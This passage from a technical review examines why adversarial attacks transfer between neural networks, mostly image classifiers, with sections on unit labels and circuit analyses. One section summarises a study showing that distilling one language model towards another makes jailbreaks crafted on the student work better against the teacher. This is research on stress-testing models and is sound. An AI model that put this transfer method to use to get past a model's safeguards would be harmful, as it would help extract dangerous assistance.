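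Decorrelation was less successful on harder data. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, trained groups of networks to detect heart conditions and averaged their outputs. On single-channel recordings with four classes, decorrelation raised accuracy under a fairly strong PGD attack from 2.8% to 15.1%. On 12-channel recordings with nine classes, accuracy under the weakest PGD attack was 33.0% without decorrelation and 28.8% with it. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that the final layer needs more dimensions when there are more classes, because the networks' features must still predict the same classes. These attacks had full access to every network in the group, so they tested for weaknesses the networks shared. An attack made on one network might still have transferred less to the others.

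### Training one network to resemble another

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) made networks more alike. They studied jailbreaks, which are texts that make language models comply with harmful requests.

The researchers first measured how similar 20 openly available models were. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded its activations four-fifths of the way through its layers, and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. They defined the similarity of two models as the Jaccard similarity of their sets of neighbour pairs, which would be about 0.005 by chance.

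Angell and colleagues next applied 33 kinds of attack to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses from each model to every resulting text. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how fully it provided the harmful help. For each pair of models, they tested how well a text's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, and it was also good for some dissimilar ones. High similarity may therefore be enough for this kind of transfer, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose the layer depth at which similarity best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it is.

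To raise similarity, the researchers used distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the responses of another (the teacher), in three pairs of models from different families. The student was then the source model and the teacher was the target. The training data combined the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions with the student's own refusals of harmful ones, and contained no teacher responses to harmful requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of neighbours in common rose from about 44% to 59%. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. In all three pairs, the attacks that worked well on the student became more successful on the teacher.

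In one test, Angell and colleagues used the same attack texts before and after distillation. The teacher did not change, so each text remained exactly as effective against it, and only the set of texts that counted as strong attacks on the student changed. The student's weaknesses may have become a better guide to the teacher's. But the student may also have become stricter after training on thousands of extra examples of refusal, so that only texts that work on most models still counted as strong. A second test gives better evidence because it used new attacks optimised on each student. Attacks made on distilled students transferred better than those made on the original models.

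The larger problem is that distillation teaches the student to behave like the teacher, so the overlap in neighbours could be a by-product of copying outputs. Papernot and colleagues also trained their substitute classifiers on a target's labels to make them behave like the target. The timing also gives little support to the idea that neighbour overlap directly causes transfer. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different course. Angell and colleagues think the two differed because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

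They conclude that transfer results from aligned representations, but their experiment cannot rule out similar behaviour as the cause. A better test would train the student to arrange its representations of prompts as the teacher does, while keeping its responses close to those it gave before training. Another option is to use the control experiments, in which distillation between models of the same family hardly changed how similar their representations were. If attacks transferred better between those models afterwards, copied behaviour would be the likelier cause.

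### Using hardened networks as sources

Adversarial training changes which features an image classifier relies on, and researchers can vary its strength. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had predicted that slightly robust networks would be good sources of transferable adversarial examples, and they tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They trained a series of ResNet-50 networks, each with a different maximum perturbation length, from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. They then attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, which allows a perturbation length of up to about 24 on an image of standard size. Each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class.

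Every source had the same targets, so the targets' accuracy and gradient size cannot explain why one source worked better than another.

To examine the targets' features, Springer and colleagues made a second set of altered images. They took two unrelated photographs and changed one until it produced nearly the same activations as the other in the source's last hidden layer. They then gave the altered photograph and the other one to the target and measured the cosine similarity between its last-layer activations for the two. A high value means the attack changed the target's features in roughly the same way as the source's. The table gives results for sources trained with maximum lengths of 0, 0.1 and 1. CLIP is a network trained to match images with text.

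| Target | Chosen class, source 0 | Chosen class, source 0.1 | Chosen class, source 1 | Cosine, source 0 | Cosine, source 0.1 | Cosine, source 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
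| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Attacks transferred much better when the source network was slightly robust. Both measures rank these three sources in the same order for eight of the ten targets that have figures for both. This is what one would expect if attacks from slightly robust networks transfer better because those networks share more features with the targets.

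The cosine is less useful for comparing targets. With an ordinary source, CLIP had a cosine of 0.53 and almost no transfer, while EfficientNetB4 had a cosine of 0.09 and gave the chosen class 39.6% of the time. Activations in some networks may be fairly similar for any two images, which would raise the cosine even without an attack. The EfficientNetB4 result suggests that an attack can produce the chosen class without changing most of the target's features. Springer and colleagues infer that ordinary networks may share only a few highly vulnerable features. If so, the Jaccard similarity of two long lists of important units could be low even when attacks transfer.

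However, the cosine isn't an independent measure of overlap, because it also reflects how well an attack transfers. Anything that makes a source's perturbations more effective in general could raise both the cosine and the transfer rate. Smoothness could do this, although the attack blurred the gradient at every step for every source, which should have reduced the differences between sources. Hardening could also do it by removing small peaks from the source's loss. Demontis and colleagues gave that explanation for why attacks crafted on strongly regularized models transfer better, and it doesn't require the networks to share more internal features.

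More hardening eventually made the sources worse. With a maximum length of 5, the cosine for VGG16 fell back to 0.33, the same as for the ordinary source. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks ignore many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use, so attacks made on robust networks don't change those features. The results for hardened targets fit this account, since attacks from ordinary sources hardly transferred to them and transfer rose substantially as the source became more robust. It is less clear why the best sources for ordinary and hardened targets would differ so much if smoother perturbations were simply better.

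### When source and target are both hardened

For *Defense That Attacks*, researchers trained hardened versions of 36 designs, then tested transfer from four small networks to eight larger ones, using ordinary and hardened versions of each. Their attack follows integrated gradients, which average the input gradient along a path from a black image to the real one. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images attacked at 16/255, so a lower number means more transfer.

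| Source | Hardened targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Hardened sources were more effective against both kinds of target, and the difference was much larger when the targets were hardened too. Comparisons within a column are fairly safe because they use the same targets. Comparisons within a row are less safe because the hardened versions of the target designs classified only about 59% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, whereas ordinary versions usually classify 75% or more correctly. The final accuracy of 13.2% is therefore not clear evidence that hardened networks are more vulnerable to hardened sources than ordinary networks are.

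The paper bases its explanation on maps that, for hardened networks, highlighted parts of the object, such as an ostrich's head and legs. For an ordinary network, they highlighted feather texture and patches of background. The paper doesn't measure similarity numerically, and two networks could rely on the same part of a picture but respond differently to small changes in it.

Wang and colleagues measured such responses and controlled for clean accuracy. They computed the gradient of each classifier's loss with respect to every pixel value, then made a map by replacing each gradient with its sign (+1 or −1), or with 0 if its size was not above a small threshold. They measured the similarity of two classifiers as the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. Unrelated maps with random signs would have an average cosine of about zero, and only pairs of hardened classifiers were consistently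 above that.

The transfer tests used PGD attacks with a limit of 4/255 on 500 images that every classifier labeled correctly. The success rate averaged 5.8% between hardened classifiers of different designs, and 2.8% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to ordinary classifiers of other designs. The raw difference is small, partly because hardened targets resist even direct attacks, which succeeded only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. Dividing each transfer success rate by the direct rate gives an average of about 18% between hardened classifiers, compared with about 3% for the ordinary ones if direct attacks on those nearly always succeed.

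This division corrects for much of the effect of gradient size but may overcorrect. The few images on which a direct attack fools a hardened network probably lie close to a class boundary, where many different perturbations would work. Testing random noise of the same size would show how much of the 18% requires any similarity between the networks.

Attacks from a hardened ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary one 5.6% of the time, while attacks in the other direction succeeded 0.4% of the time (two images). Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the hardened network's smaller and more concentrated sensitive regions. Gradient size may explain part of the difference. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so under the formula of Demontis and colleagues, a small step does more damage to the target with the larger gradient.

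Wang and colleagues made a closer comparison using image encoders. They attached four encoders of the same design to one language model, which answered questions about pictures. One was the ordinary CLIP encoder, and the other three were hardened against attacks. Attacks on the ordinary encoder transferred to the hardened ones at most 0.6% of the time. Between two of the hardened encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, attacks succeeded 11.6% and 11.8% of the time, nearly as often as direct attacks on them (12.8% and 13.8%). A shared encoder design and language model were therefore not enough for much transfer, and the way the encoders respond to small changes in the picture mattered more.

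Another of their experiments shows this even more clearly. They placed different purifiers, which try to remove perturbations, in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50. Attacks optimised through a simple averaging filter always succeeded when the target used a Gaussian blur, but only 7.4% of the time when it used DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. Attacks made through another diffusion purifier succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time, so the low rate was not simply due to DiffPure being too strong to attack. The classifier was the same throughout, so sharing all its units is not enough for transfer if preprocessing makes those units respond to different changes in the pixels.

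Adversarial training changes accuracy, gradient size, the appearance of perturbations and, by design, the way a network responds to altered images. These experiments show that adversarial training can make separately trained networks vulnerable to the same attacks. But the sensitivity maps come from input gradients, so they measure shared behaviour and cannot show whether the adversarially trained networks have corresponding internal features.

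### Attacking one unit at a time

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, left the networks alone and varied which unit of the source an attack disturbed. The source was VGG16, and the units were the 512 channels of one middle layer. For each channel, they trained a separate generator, a network that adds a perturbation of at most 10/255 to any image it receives. The generator for channel $j$ tried to make the difference

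$$\lVert f^j(x) - f^j(x_a) \rVert_2^2$$

as large as possible, where $f^j$ is the channel's activation, $x$ the original image and $x_a$ the altered one. Neither the image's class nor VGG16's output appears in this formula.

They first trained all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, and measured each one's fooling rate, the share of images for which a network changes its answer. Nearly all the generators had high fooling rates on VGG16, but fooling rates on a separately trained DenseNet121 varied widely. They then selected the 40 generators that transferred best to DenseNet121 and trained them fully.

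Across 41 ImageNet networks, the top 20 generators had average fooling rates ranging from 43.4% for channel 241 to 64.4% for channel 391. The range over the whole layer is probably much wider, since these generators were among the best. A Jaccard score that counts both channels as important units of VGG16 would not reflect this difference.

Earlier attacks that tried to disturb the whole layer were less effective. Nakka and Alahi found that one of them strongly changed a few channels that respond to circular textures and left about 83% of channels almost unaffected. On average, that attack fooled 16 convolutional networks on 71.5% of images, 18 hybrid or efficient designs on 35.4% and seven transformers on 15.5%. The generator for channel 250, which had ranked first on DenseNet121, reached 84.0%, 53.6% and 25.0% in the same three groups.

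The best units for attacking one network also tended to be the best for attacking another. The paper lists the top 40 channels for attacking each of three networks. The DenseNet121 and ResNet152 lists share 32 channels, a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, compared with about 0.04 for random lists. The list for VGG16, the source network, shares only 20 channels with either of them. An attack's effect on the source network is therefore a weaker guide to transfer than its effect on another network. The VGG16 ranking may also be noisy, because nearly all the generators fooled VGG16 at high rates.

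Nakka and Alahi take the results as evidence that neurons in different networks represent similar things. Since every comparison used the same networks, accuracy, gradient size and input-output agreement can't explain why one channel worked better than another. But each generator produced its own kind of texture, and some textures may hide more of an image's content or disrupt any network that relies on fine detail. The fooling rate counts every change of answer, so it can't rule this out. On one of the transformers, ViT-B/16, the generator for channel 250 reached 18.0%, barely above the 17.5% from an older attack that targets only the source's final output. Without a noise baseline, it is unclear whether either figure shows any transfer.

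Nakka and Alahi also did not measure what happened inside the target networks. A researcher could find the DenseNet121 unit that best matches channel 391 of VGG16, check that the attack changes its activation, and then switch it off. If the attack then fooled DenseNet121 much less often, and switching off other equally important units had little effect, the shared unit would be a cause of transfer. The test would use the same source network and altered images throughout, and measure accuracy on clean images to see how much the target's ordinary behaviour had changed.

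## When the same label hides a different mechanism

Labels are easy to compare, but two networks can have matching labels and still work differently. To check whether an attack on one VGG16 channel works through a matching unit of DenseNet121, a researcher first has to find that unit, and the quickest way is to match units by their concept labels. Researchers also compare output labels to see whether two fooled networks gave the same wrong class.

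### How units get their labels

Network Dissection, a 2017 method, uses images in which people have outlined and named objects, parts and colours. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applied it to each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes.

1. Run the images through the network and mark the pixels where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%.
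2. For each of 1,105 named concepts, compute the Jaccard similarity between the marked pixels and the pixels people outlined for that concept.
3. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score.

The best score averaged only 0.059. If the two regions were the same size, about 11% of each would overlap the other, so the highest-scoring name can still be a poor description.

CLIP-Dissect labels units without outlines drawn by people. CLIP scores how well each image fits each phrase on a list, and the method gives each unit the phrase whose scores best match its activations across the images. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that labels based on activation patterns have a weakness, because a unit for noses and a unit for eyes are active on the same photographs of faces and so have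 similar patterns.

SemanticLens takes the 30 or so images that activate a unit most and crops each one to the part the unit responds to. A CLIP-type network turns the crops into vectors. The method averages these vectors and compares the result with the vectors for a list of phrases. The unit is labeled with the closest phrase, or left unlabeled if an empty phrase fits just as well.

### What the labels leave out

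All three methods can miss what a unit does when it is weakly active. Network Dissection keeps only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, and SemanticLens uses a few dozen images out of more than a million. CLIP-Dissect uses all of a unit's activations, but the phrase it assigns may not fit the weak ones. An attack that works by changing many units slightly may depend on these weak activations.

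A label can also be too narrow. Network Dissection labeled unit 106 of the ResNet-18 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Mu and Andreas then searched for combinations of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not". The best ten-concept description scored 0.17 and listed tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields. If a second network had a unit that responded only to bullrings, comparing labels would count the two units as a match.

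A label also doesn't describe what later layers do with a unit. Dreyer and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one of them for longer. One network used a mop-like unit to recognise both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with white coats that look like mops. The network trained for longer had a unit specific to the dog. An attack that activates the mop-like unit could push an image towards either class, so the same change might lead to different errors in the two networks.

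Labelled units can leave much of a network's behaviour unexplained. Dreyer and colleagues found that a VGG-16 skin cancer classifier relied on rulers, plasters and reddened skin in medical photographs. They removed the units with those labels, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output. But when they added a red tint to images of lesions other than melanoma, accuracy on those images still fell by more than 20%. Other units must have passed on much of the same information. Retraining the network on images with artificial rulers and plasters reduced the problem far more than removing the units did.

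Finally, labels come from unaltered images, so they don't show how units respond to small perturbations. The two units in the earlier example that copy neighbouring pixels would get the same label. Dreyer and colleagues give a more natural example. The labelling network may treat units for zebra stripes and fish stripes as similar when they respond to different inputs.

### How often labels match by chance

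Many units can have the same label, which raises the overlap expected by chance. Suppose the 50 most important units in each of two networks draw their labels at random from a list of $L = 40$. The chance that a particular label appears at least once among $k = 50$ units is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)^{k} \approx 0.72$$

Each network therefore covers about 29 of the 40 labels. About 21 labels appear in both networks and about 37 in at least one, which gives an expected Jaccard similarity of

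$$J \approx \frac{q}{2 - q} \approx 0.56$$

The figure was 0.05 for random sets of 50 matched units in a layer of 512. A reported label overlap of 0.6 may therefore mean almost nothing.

A longer list of labels lowers the chance level less than one might hope, because different units often get the same label. In Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18, each label in use applied to 2.61 units on average, so the 512 units had only about 196 different labels. If all 196 were equally common, two random sets of 50 units would score about 0.13 on average.

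Some labels are much more common than others. Dreyer and colleagues counted over a hundred dog-related units in a 2,048-unit layer of a ResNet-50. If 50 units were drawn at random from each of two such networks, "dog" would appear in both samples about 84% of the time. The right baseline is therefore to draw random units from each network many times, keeping their existing labels, and compute the overlap each time.

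A shared label is also weak evidence that two units match. If each of the hundred dog units has exactly one true counterpart among a hundred dog units in a second network, 10,000 pairs share the label but only 100 of them are correct matches.

More detailed descriptions cause the opposite problem. When Mu and Andreas allowed three concepts per description, 97% of the resulting descriptions each applied to only one unit, and with ten concepts all of them did. Two networks would probably share very few such descriptions, even if their units were similar. Changing the amount of detail in the labels can therefore move the overlap score from nearly 1 to nearly 0 even when the networks stay the same.

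Even a perfect match between two classifiers' feature labels would not guarantee that attacks transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained toy classifiers on uncorrelated data, and attacks transferred between them only 5% of the time. If someone named the features in these classifiers after their classes, every pair would have a Jaccard similarity of 1, though this is an inference because nobody has labelled them.

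### Using labels to fool other networks

Labels can still help an attacker. For each scene, Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight on that class and a description that suggested a weakness. They used these descriptions to edit photographs by hand, then tried the edits on the ResNet-18 and on three other scene classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161).

One unit that contributed strongly to "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. Turning the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the models. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room", but this did not happen across the other models.

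The igloo edit worked fairly reliably on the ResNet-18 at different sizes and positions, as long as the igloo was not too small. An edit can therefore exploit a stable property of one network that other networks trained on the same scenes do not have.

Mu and Andreas think the blue-water edit transferred because the models had picked up the same bias in the training data. That explanation fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues, but it doesn't show that the other networks have a unit for water that isn't blue. A network could make the same error with separate units for water and blue. The edits are also few and plainly visible, so they are weak evidence about ordinary adversarial examples. Mu and Andreas warn against treating a unit's description as proof of what causes a network's answer.

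### The same wrong class or a different one

The other kind of label is the class the network predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that fooled networks often predict the same wrong digit. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) later reported the same tendency on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and named it the "same mistake" effect.

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) separately counted transferred examples that both networks assigned to the same wrong class ("same mistakes") and those they assigned to different wrong classes ("different mistakes"). They used three image datasets with ten classes each and kept only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack. Most transferred examples caused the same mistake. Across target models, the correlation between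 the rate of same mistakes and the overall transfer rate was above 0.99.

However, different mistakes occurred even between networks with the same design and starting weights, which differed only in random details of training such as the order of the images. With a one-step targeted attack on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, different mistakes between these networks made up about 20% of the examples that fooled the source. Larger perturbations caused more same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

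Waseda and colleagues chose a random wrong class as the target for each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked a ResNet-18, and tested the altered images on a VGG-16. The table shows the results. In the second column, the attack also had to work on a DenseNet-121.

| Outcome | Attack on ResNet-18 | Attack on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 correct | 3,910 | 1,954 |
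| Both fooled, different wrong classes | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong class | 426 | 842 |

In the first column, the transfer rate is 14.7%, and 63% of the transferred examples caused the same mistake. If VGG-16 had picked among the nine wrong classes at random, the figure would be 11%. The attack's target class was chosen at random, which matters because resemblance between classes doesn't explain why both networks would classify a cat as "ship". In an untargeted attack, both might classify a cat as "dog" simply because cats look like dogs, and any disturbance could have the same result.

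Adding the second source network nearly doubled the number of same mistakes, and different mistakes became slightly less common. Waseda and colleagues argue that this is because the combined attack has to use patterns that several networks treat as evidence for the chosen class. The combined attack fooled ResNet-18 itself much less often, presumably because it left out patterns that only ResNet-18 used.

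Agreement is much rarer when there are many similar classes. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* tests this on photographs of 100 aircraft variants. Of the targeted examples that transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, only 6.0% to 9.8%, depending on the attack, caused the same mistake in both models, though this is well above the 1% expected by chance.

Untargeted attacks caused the same mistake much more often in this test. When the two networks disagreed, they tended to choose different aircraft from the same manufacturer. For example, the perturbation may have added a pattern that both networks associate with Boeing aircraft, leading them to predict different but similar Boeing models. Counting these predictions as different mistakes could hide a feature the networks share.

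### Why networks make different mistakes

Waseda and colleagues suggest that one image can contain fragile patterns for two classes, and that networks weigh these patterns differently. To test this, they built images designed to push each of two networks towards a different class. On CIFAR-10, this worked more than 90% of the time.

They then repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues twice on the same altered images, first labelling each image with the class chosen for the first network, then with the class chosen for the second. When the two attacked networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, a new ResNet-18 trained on the first set of labels reached 50.1% accuracy on clean images, and one trained on the second set reached 59.2%. The altered images therefore contained useful patterns for both classes.

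The results were less consistent when the attacked networks were a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. A new VGG-16 learned from both sets of labels, reaching 53.9% and 71.0%. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with the labels for the attacked ResNet-18, but only 10.2%, no better than guessing, with those for the VGG-16. Unstable training may be a simpler explanation than ResNets being unable to use VGG-16's fragile patterns. The supplement reports a similar failure when both attacked networks were VGG-16s with the same starting weights. A new ResNet-18 there reached 63.5% with one network's labels and 11.0% with the other's.

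The experiment shows that an image can carry evidence for two wrong classes, so different mistakes are possible. But the researchers designed these images to cause different mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that such mistakes arise this way in ordinary cases. Some of the accuracy may also come from robust features, since the researchers chose the new classes at random.

The supplement also proves that two accurate classifiers can use the same features and react in opposite ways to the same attack. A small version of the argument has four features that each point weakly to the true class. Classifier A gives them weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and classifier B gives them weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. On a typical clean input, where every feature equals 1, both score 10 for the true class. If an attack reverses the first two features, the scores become

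$$A: -1 - 2 + 3 + 4 = 4, \qquad B: -4 - 3 + 2 + 1 = -4$$

A is still right and B is wrong. In the full proof, with 1,000 noisy features, both classifiers are more than 99% accurate on clean inputs. After the attack on half the features, A is still right more than 90% of the time, while B is right less than 10% of the time.

Classifiers A and B use the same features, but the two most important are features 3 and 4 for A and features 1 and 2 for B. A Jaccard score on the $k$ most important features would detect this difference with $k = 2$, where the score is 0, but not with $k = 4$, where it is 1.

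If two networks both mistake an adversarial example for the same randomly chosen class, that is good evidence that both treat some pattern in the perturbation as a sign of that class, but it doesn't show which units detect the pattern. Different mistakes are weaker evidence against shared features, since the networks may have the same features and weigh them differently.

### Transfer between networks with no classes in common

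Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that a targeted attack can transfer even when the source network was not trained on the class the attacker wants the target network to give. They combined ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "big cat" and "small vehicle", and trained the source and target networks on separate sets of 15, with no training images in common.

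The researchers first gave the source network's images to a target network and recorded its answers. For example, a target that had never learned "small vehicle" often answered "large vehicle" for images of small vehicles. The researchers then used the source's class as a stand-in for the target's answer. To make the target answer "large vehicle", they altered an image so that the source would classify it as "small vehicle".

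The experiment compared two attacks, each using two source networks together and a perturbation limit of 16/255. One attack raised the stand-in class's output score. The other made the altered image's hidden activations resemble those of the stand-in class and differ from those of the original image. The table gives the share of altered images that the target networks assigned to the desired class, averaged over six networks. The train example comes from a second, harder division of the classes.

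| Desired class in the target | Stand-in class in the source | Output attack | Hidden-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (either of two classes) | Spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| Large vehicle | Train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| Beetle | Insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| Beetle | Spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Some of these rates are higher than many attacks achieve between networks with identical classes. The target networks often classified clean pictures of boats as large vehicles, but attacks that used "boat" as the stand-in produced that answer only about 2% of the time. Those attacks still caused an error 59.9% of the time. If the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, "large vehicle" would have come up about 4% of the time.

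Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong link between two classes on clean images is not enough for targeted transfer. One possible reason is that clean images of boats and large vehicles share visible properties, such as a broad hull or body, that a small perturbation can't add.

They also used source networks trained on ImageNet to attack networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes. Eight of the 20 class pairs they tried had matching names. The hidden-layer attack produced the desired class in an average of 43.7% of cases for these pairs, compared with 26.4% for the other 12. But matching names didn't reliably predict which individual pairs would work well. "Barn" to "barn" worked only 20.9% of the time, while "mountain tent" to "campsite" worked 59.5% of the time.

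Shared fragile features would explain these results well. The links between classes were nearly the same for target networks of different designs, so they seem to come mainly from the data. But Inkawhich and colleagues did not look inside the target networks. A scaly texture could push one network towards "lizard" and another towards "snake" whether or not the two networks detect scales with corresponding parts.

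### Evidence from changing a network's parts

Two networks share a mechanism if changing corresponding parts has similar effects in both. Testing this requires interventions, such as setting a unit to zero or giving it the value it had on a different input. Most detailed work using such interventions is on language models, and it has shown that convincing results can be misleading.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested a small language model on two-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 neurons that seemed important shrank the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons also mattered on rephrased questions, and zeroing them shrank the gap by 24% on ten new questions.

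These are the usual checks, and the group passed them all. Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they had on other capital questions. This changed almost nothing, even when the other question had a different correct answer. The activations were nearly constant across questions. The model needed that constant signal, but the signal held no detectable information about Paris or any other city.

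The same thing could happen in a test of adversarial transfer. Suppose switching off a unit in DenseNet121 makes an attack crafted on VGG16 fail. The unit might detect the pattern the attack added, or it might supply a constant without which the wrong class would not get the highest score. Replacing the unit's activation with values from other images would help distinguish these possibilities.

Yavuz's second study tested whether a group of neurons is the only one that can do its job. It followed up an example in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons made a model name the wrong character when asked who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, but a model that stops after identifying the main character answers Simba.

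For each two-step question of this kind, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. Across three models from different families, the answer then began with the name that answers the first step for 26 of 32 questions. Changing random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz next tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Among the questions where changing the whole group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

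Two researchers could study the same network, each find a different small group of units that is enough to change the answer, and report a Jaccard similarity of 0 because the groups share no units. A low overlap score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they work differently, unless the researchers have looked for alternative groups in each. Yavuz tested small models on few questions and drew the groups only from neurons he had already selected. An exploratory analysis also suggests that separate groups are common mainly when the model is unsure of its answer.

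*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies circuits, the sets of connected parts that produce a behaviour, in five language models. It compares the circuits found with different groups of inputs. Connections that appeared in only one group's circuit also raised accuracy on the other groups, so circuits with different connections could serve the same function.

### Overlap that is not specific to a task

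High overlap can be just as misleading. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five language models on six tasks, from addition to science questions. They searched once using large components (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons) and once using single neurons. For each task, they collected the parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples.

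Circuits made of large components were consistent but hardly specific to the task. The common components made up a median of 88.6% of the circuit for a single example, but removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to the task but far less consistent. Removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on it by 29.4 points more than removing another task's, but the common neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit.

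Li and Subramani's results suggest that many of the components two tasks share are needed for every task. Earlier researchers had sometimes taken such components as a sign that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Large-component circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56 under one attribution method. Circuits found for the same task with two attribution methods had a similarity of only 0.23, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

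This suggests a simple check on any claim that two image classifiers recognise trucks in the same way. If they do, switching off the shared truck units should lower both networks' accuracy on trucks more than their accuracy on birds. If accuracy on birds falls as much, the units are probably general-purpose.

Networks that do the same task can also differ inside. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how language models decide which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes used similar circuits, in which a few attention heads supplied the relevant information. In models from other families, that information appeared much earlier and was spread over many parts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) likewise found that three language models of different designs, each with about a billion parameters, used different circuits for combined tasks.

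### Circuits shared by two vision models

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far that vision models share mechanisms. An earlier method, *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gives different models a shared dictionary for one layer's activations. The new method covers many layers of two models at once and learns how features in one layer produce features in later ones. The researchers call the result a universal circuit.

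For each class, the researchers reduced each model's circuit to the features it needed, then took the features that remained in both circuits. These shared features, usually a few hundred per pair of models, gave 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy on their own in both models. The researchers also moved a class from one model to the other without training the second model. This is a demanding test because the features have to work inside the new network, so matching names would not be enough.

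Hundreds of other features in each pair mattered to only one model's circuit, although both models could represent them. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that the models weigh shared concepts differently, much like classifiers A and B above. If a pair had 300 features in both circuits and 300 in only one, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.5. A reader couldn't tell from that number that the shared features are nearly enough for correct classification.

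Like other shared dictionaries, this one may overstate how much the models have in common. A set of features that is enough to classify ordinary photographs may also leave out the ones an attack exploits. An attack could work mainly through features that add little to accuracy or that only the source model relies on.

A shared circuit of this kind would make a direct test of adversarial transfer possible, because its features are already matched.

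1. Attack the source model so that it classifies a truck as a bird, and record how much each shared feature changes.
2. Give the unaltered truck to the target model, and make the same changes to its shared features.
3. Repeat this with the changes from an attack that turns the same truck into a frog. This is the counterpart of Yavuz's replacement test, because it changes what the features represent while using the same features.
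4. Give the altered truck itself to the target and return the shared features to their original values. For comparison, do the same with equally many features that only the target's circuit uses and that changed by a similar amount.

The researcher would first have to check that the dictionary still describes the models' activations accurately on attacked images. If the target then predicted "bird" after the first set of changes and "frog" after the second, and went back to "truck" mainly when the shared features returned to their original values, those features would be causing the error to transfer from one network to the other.
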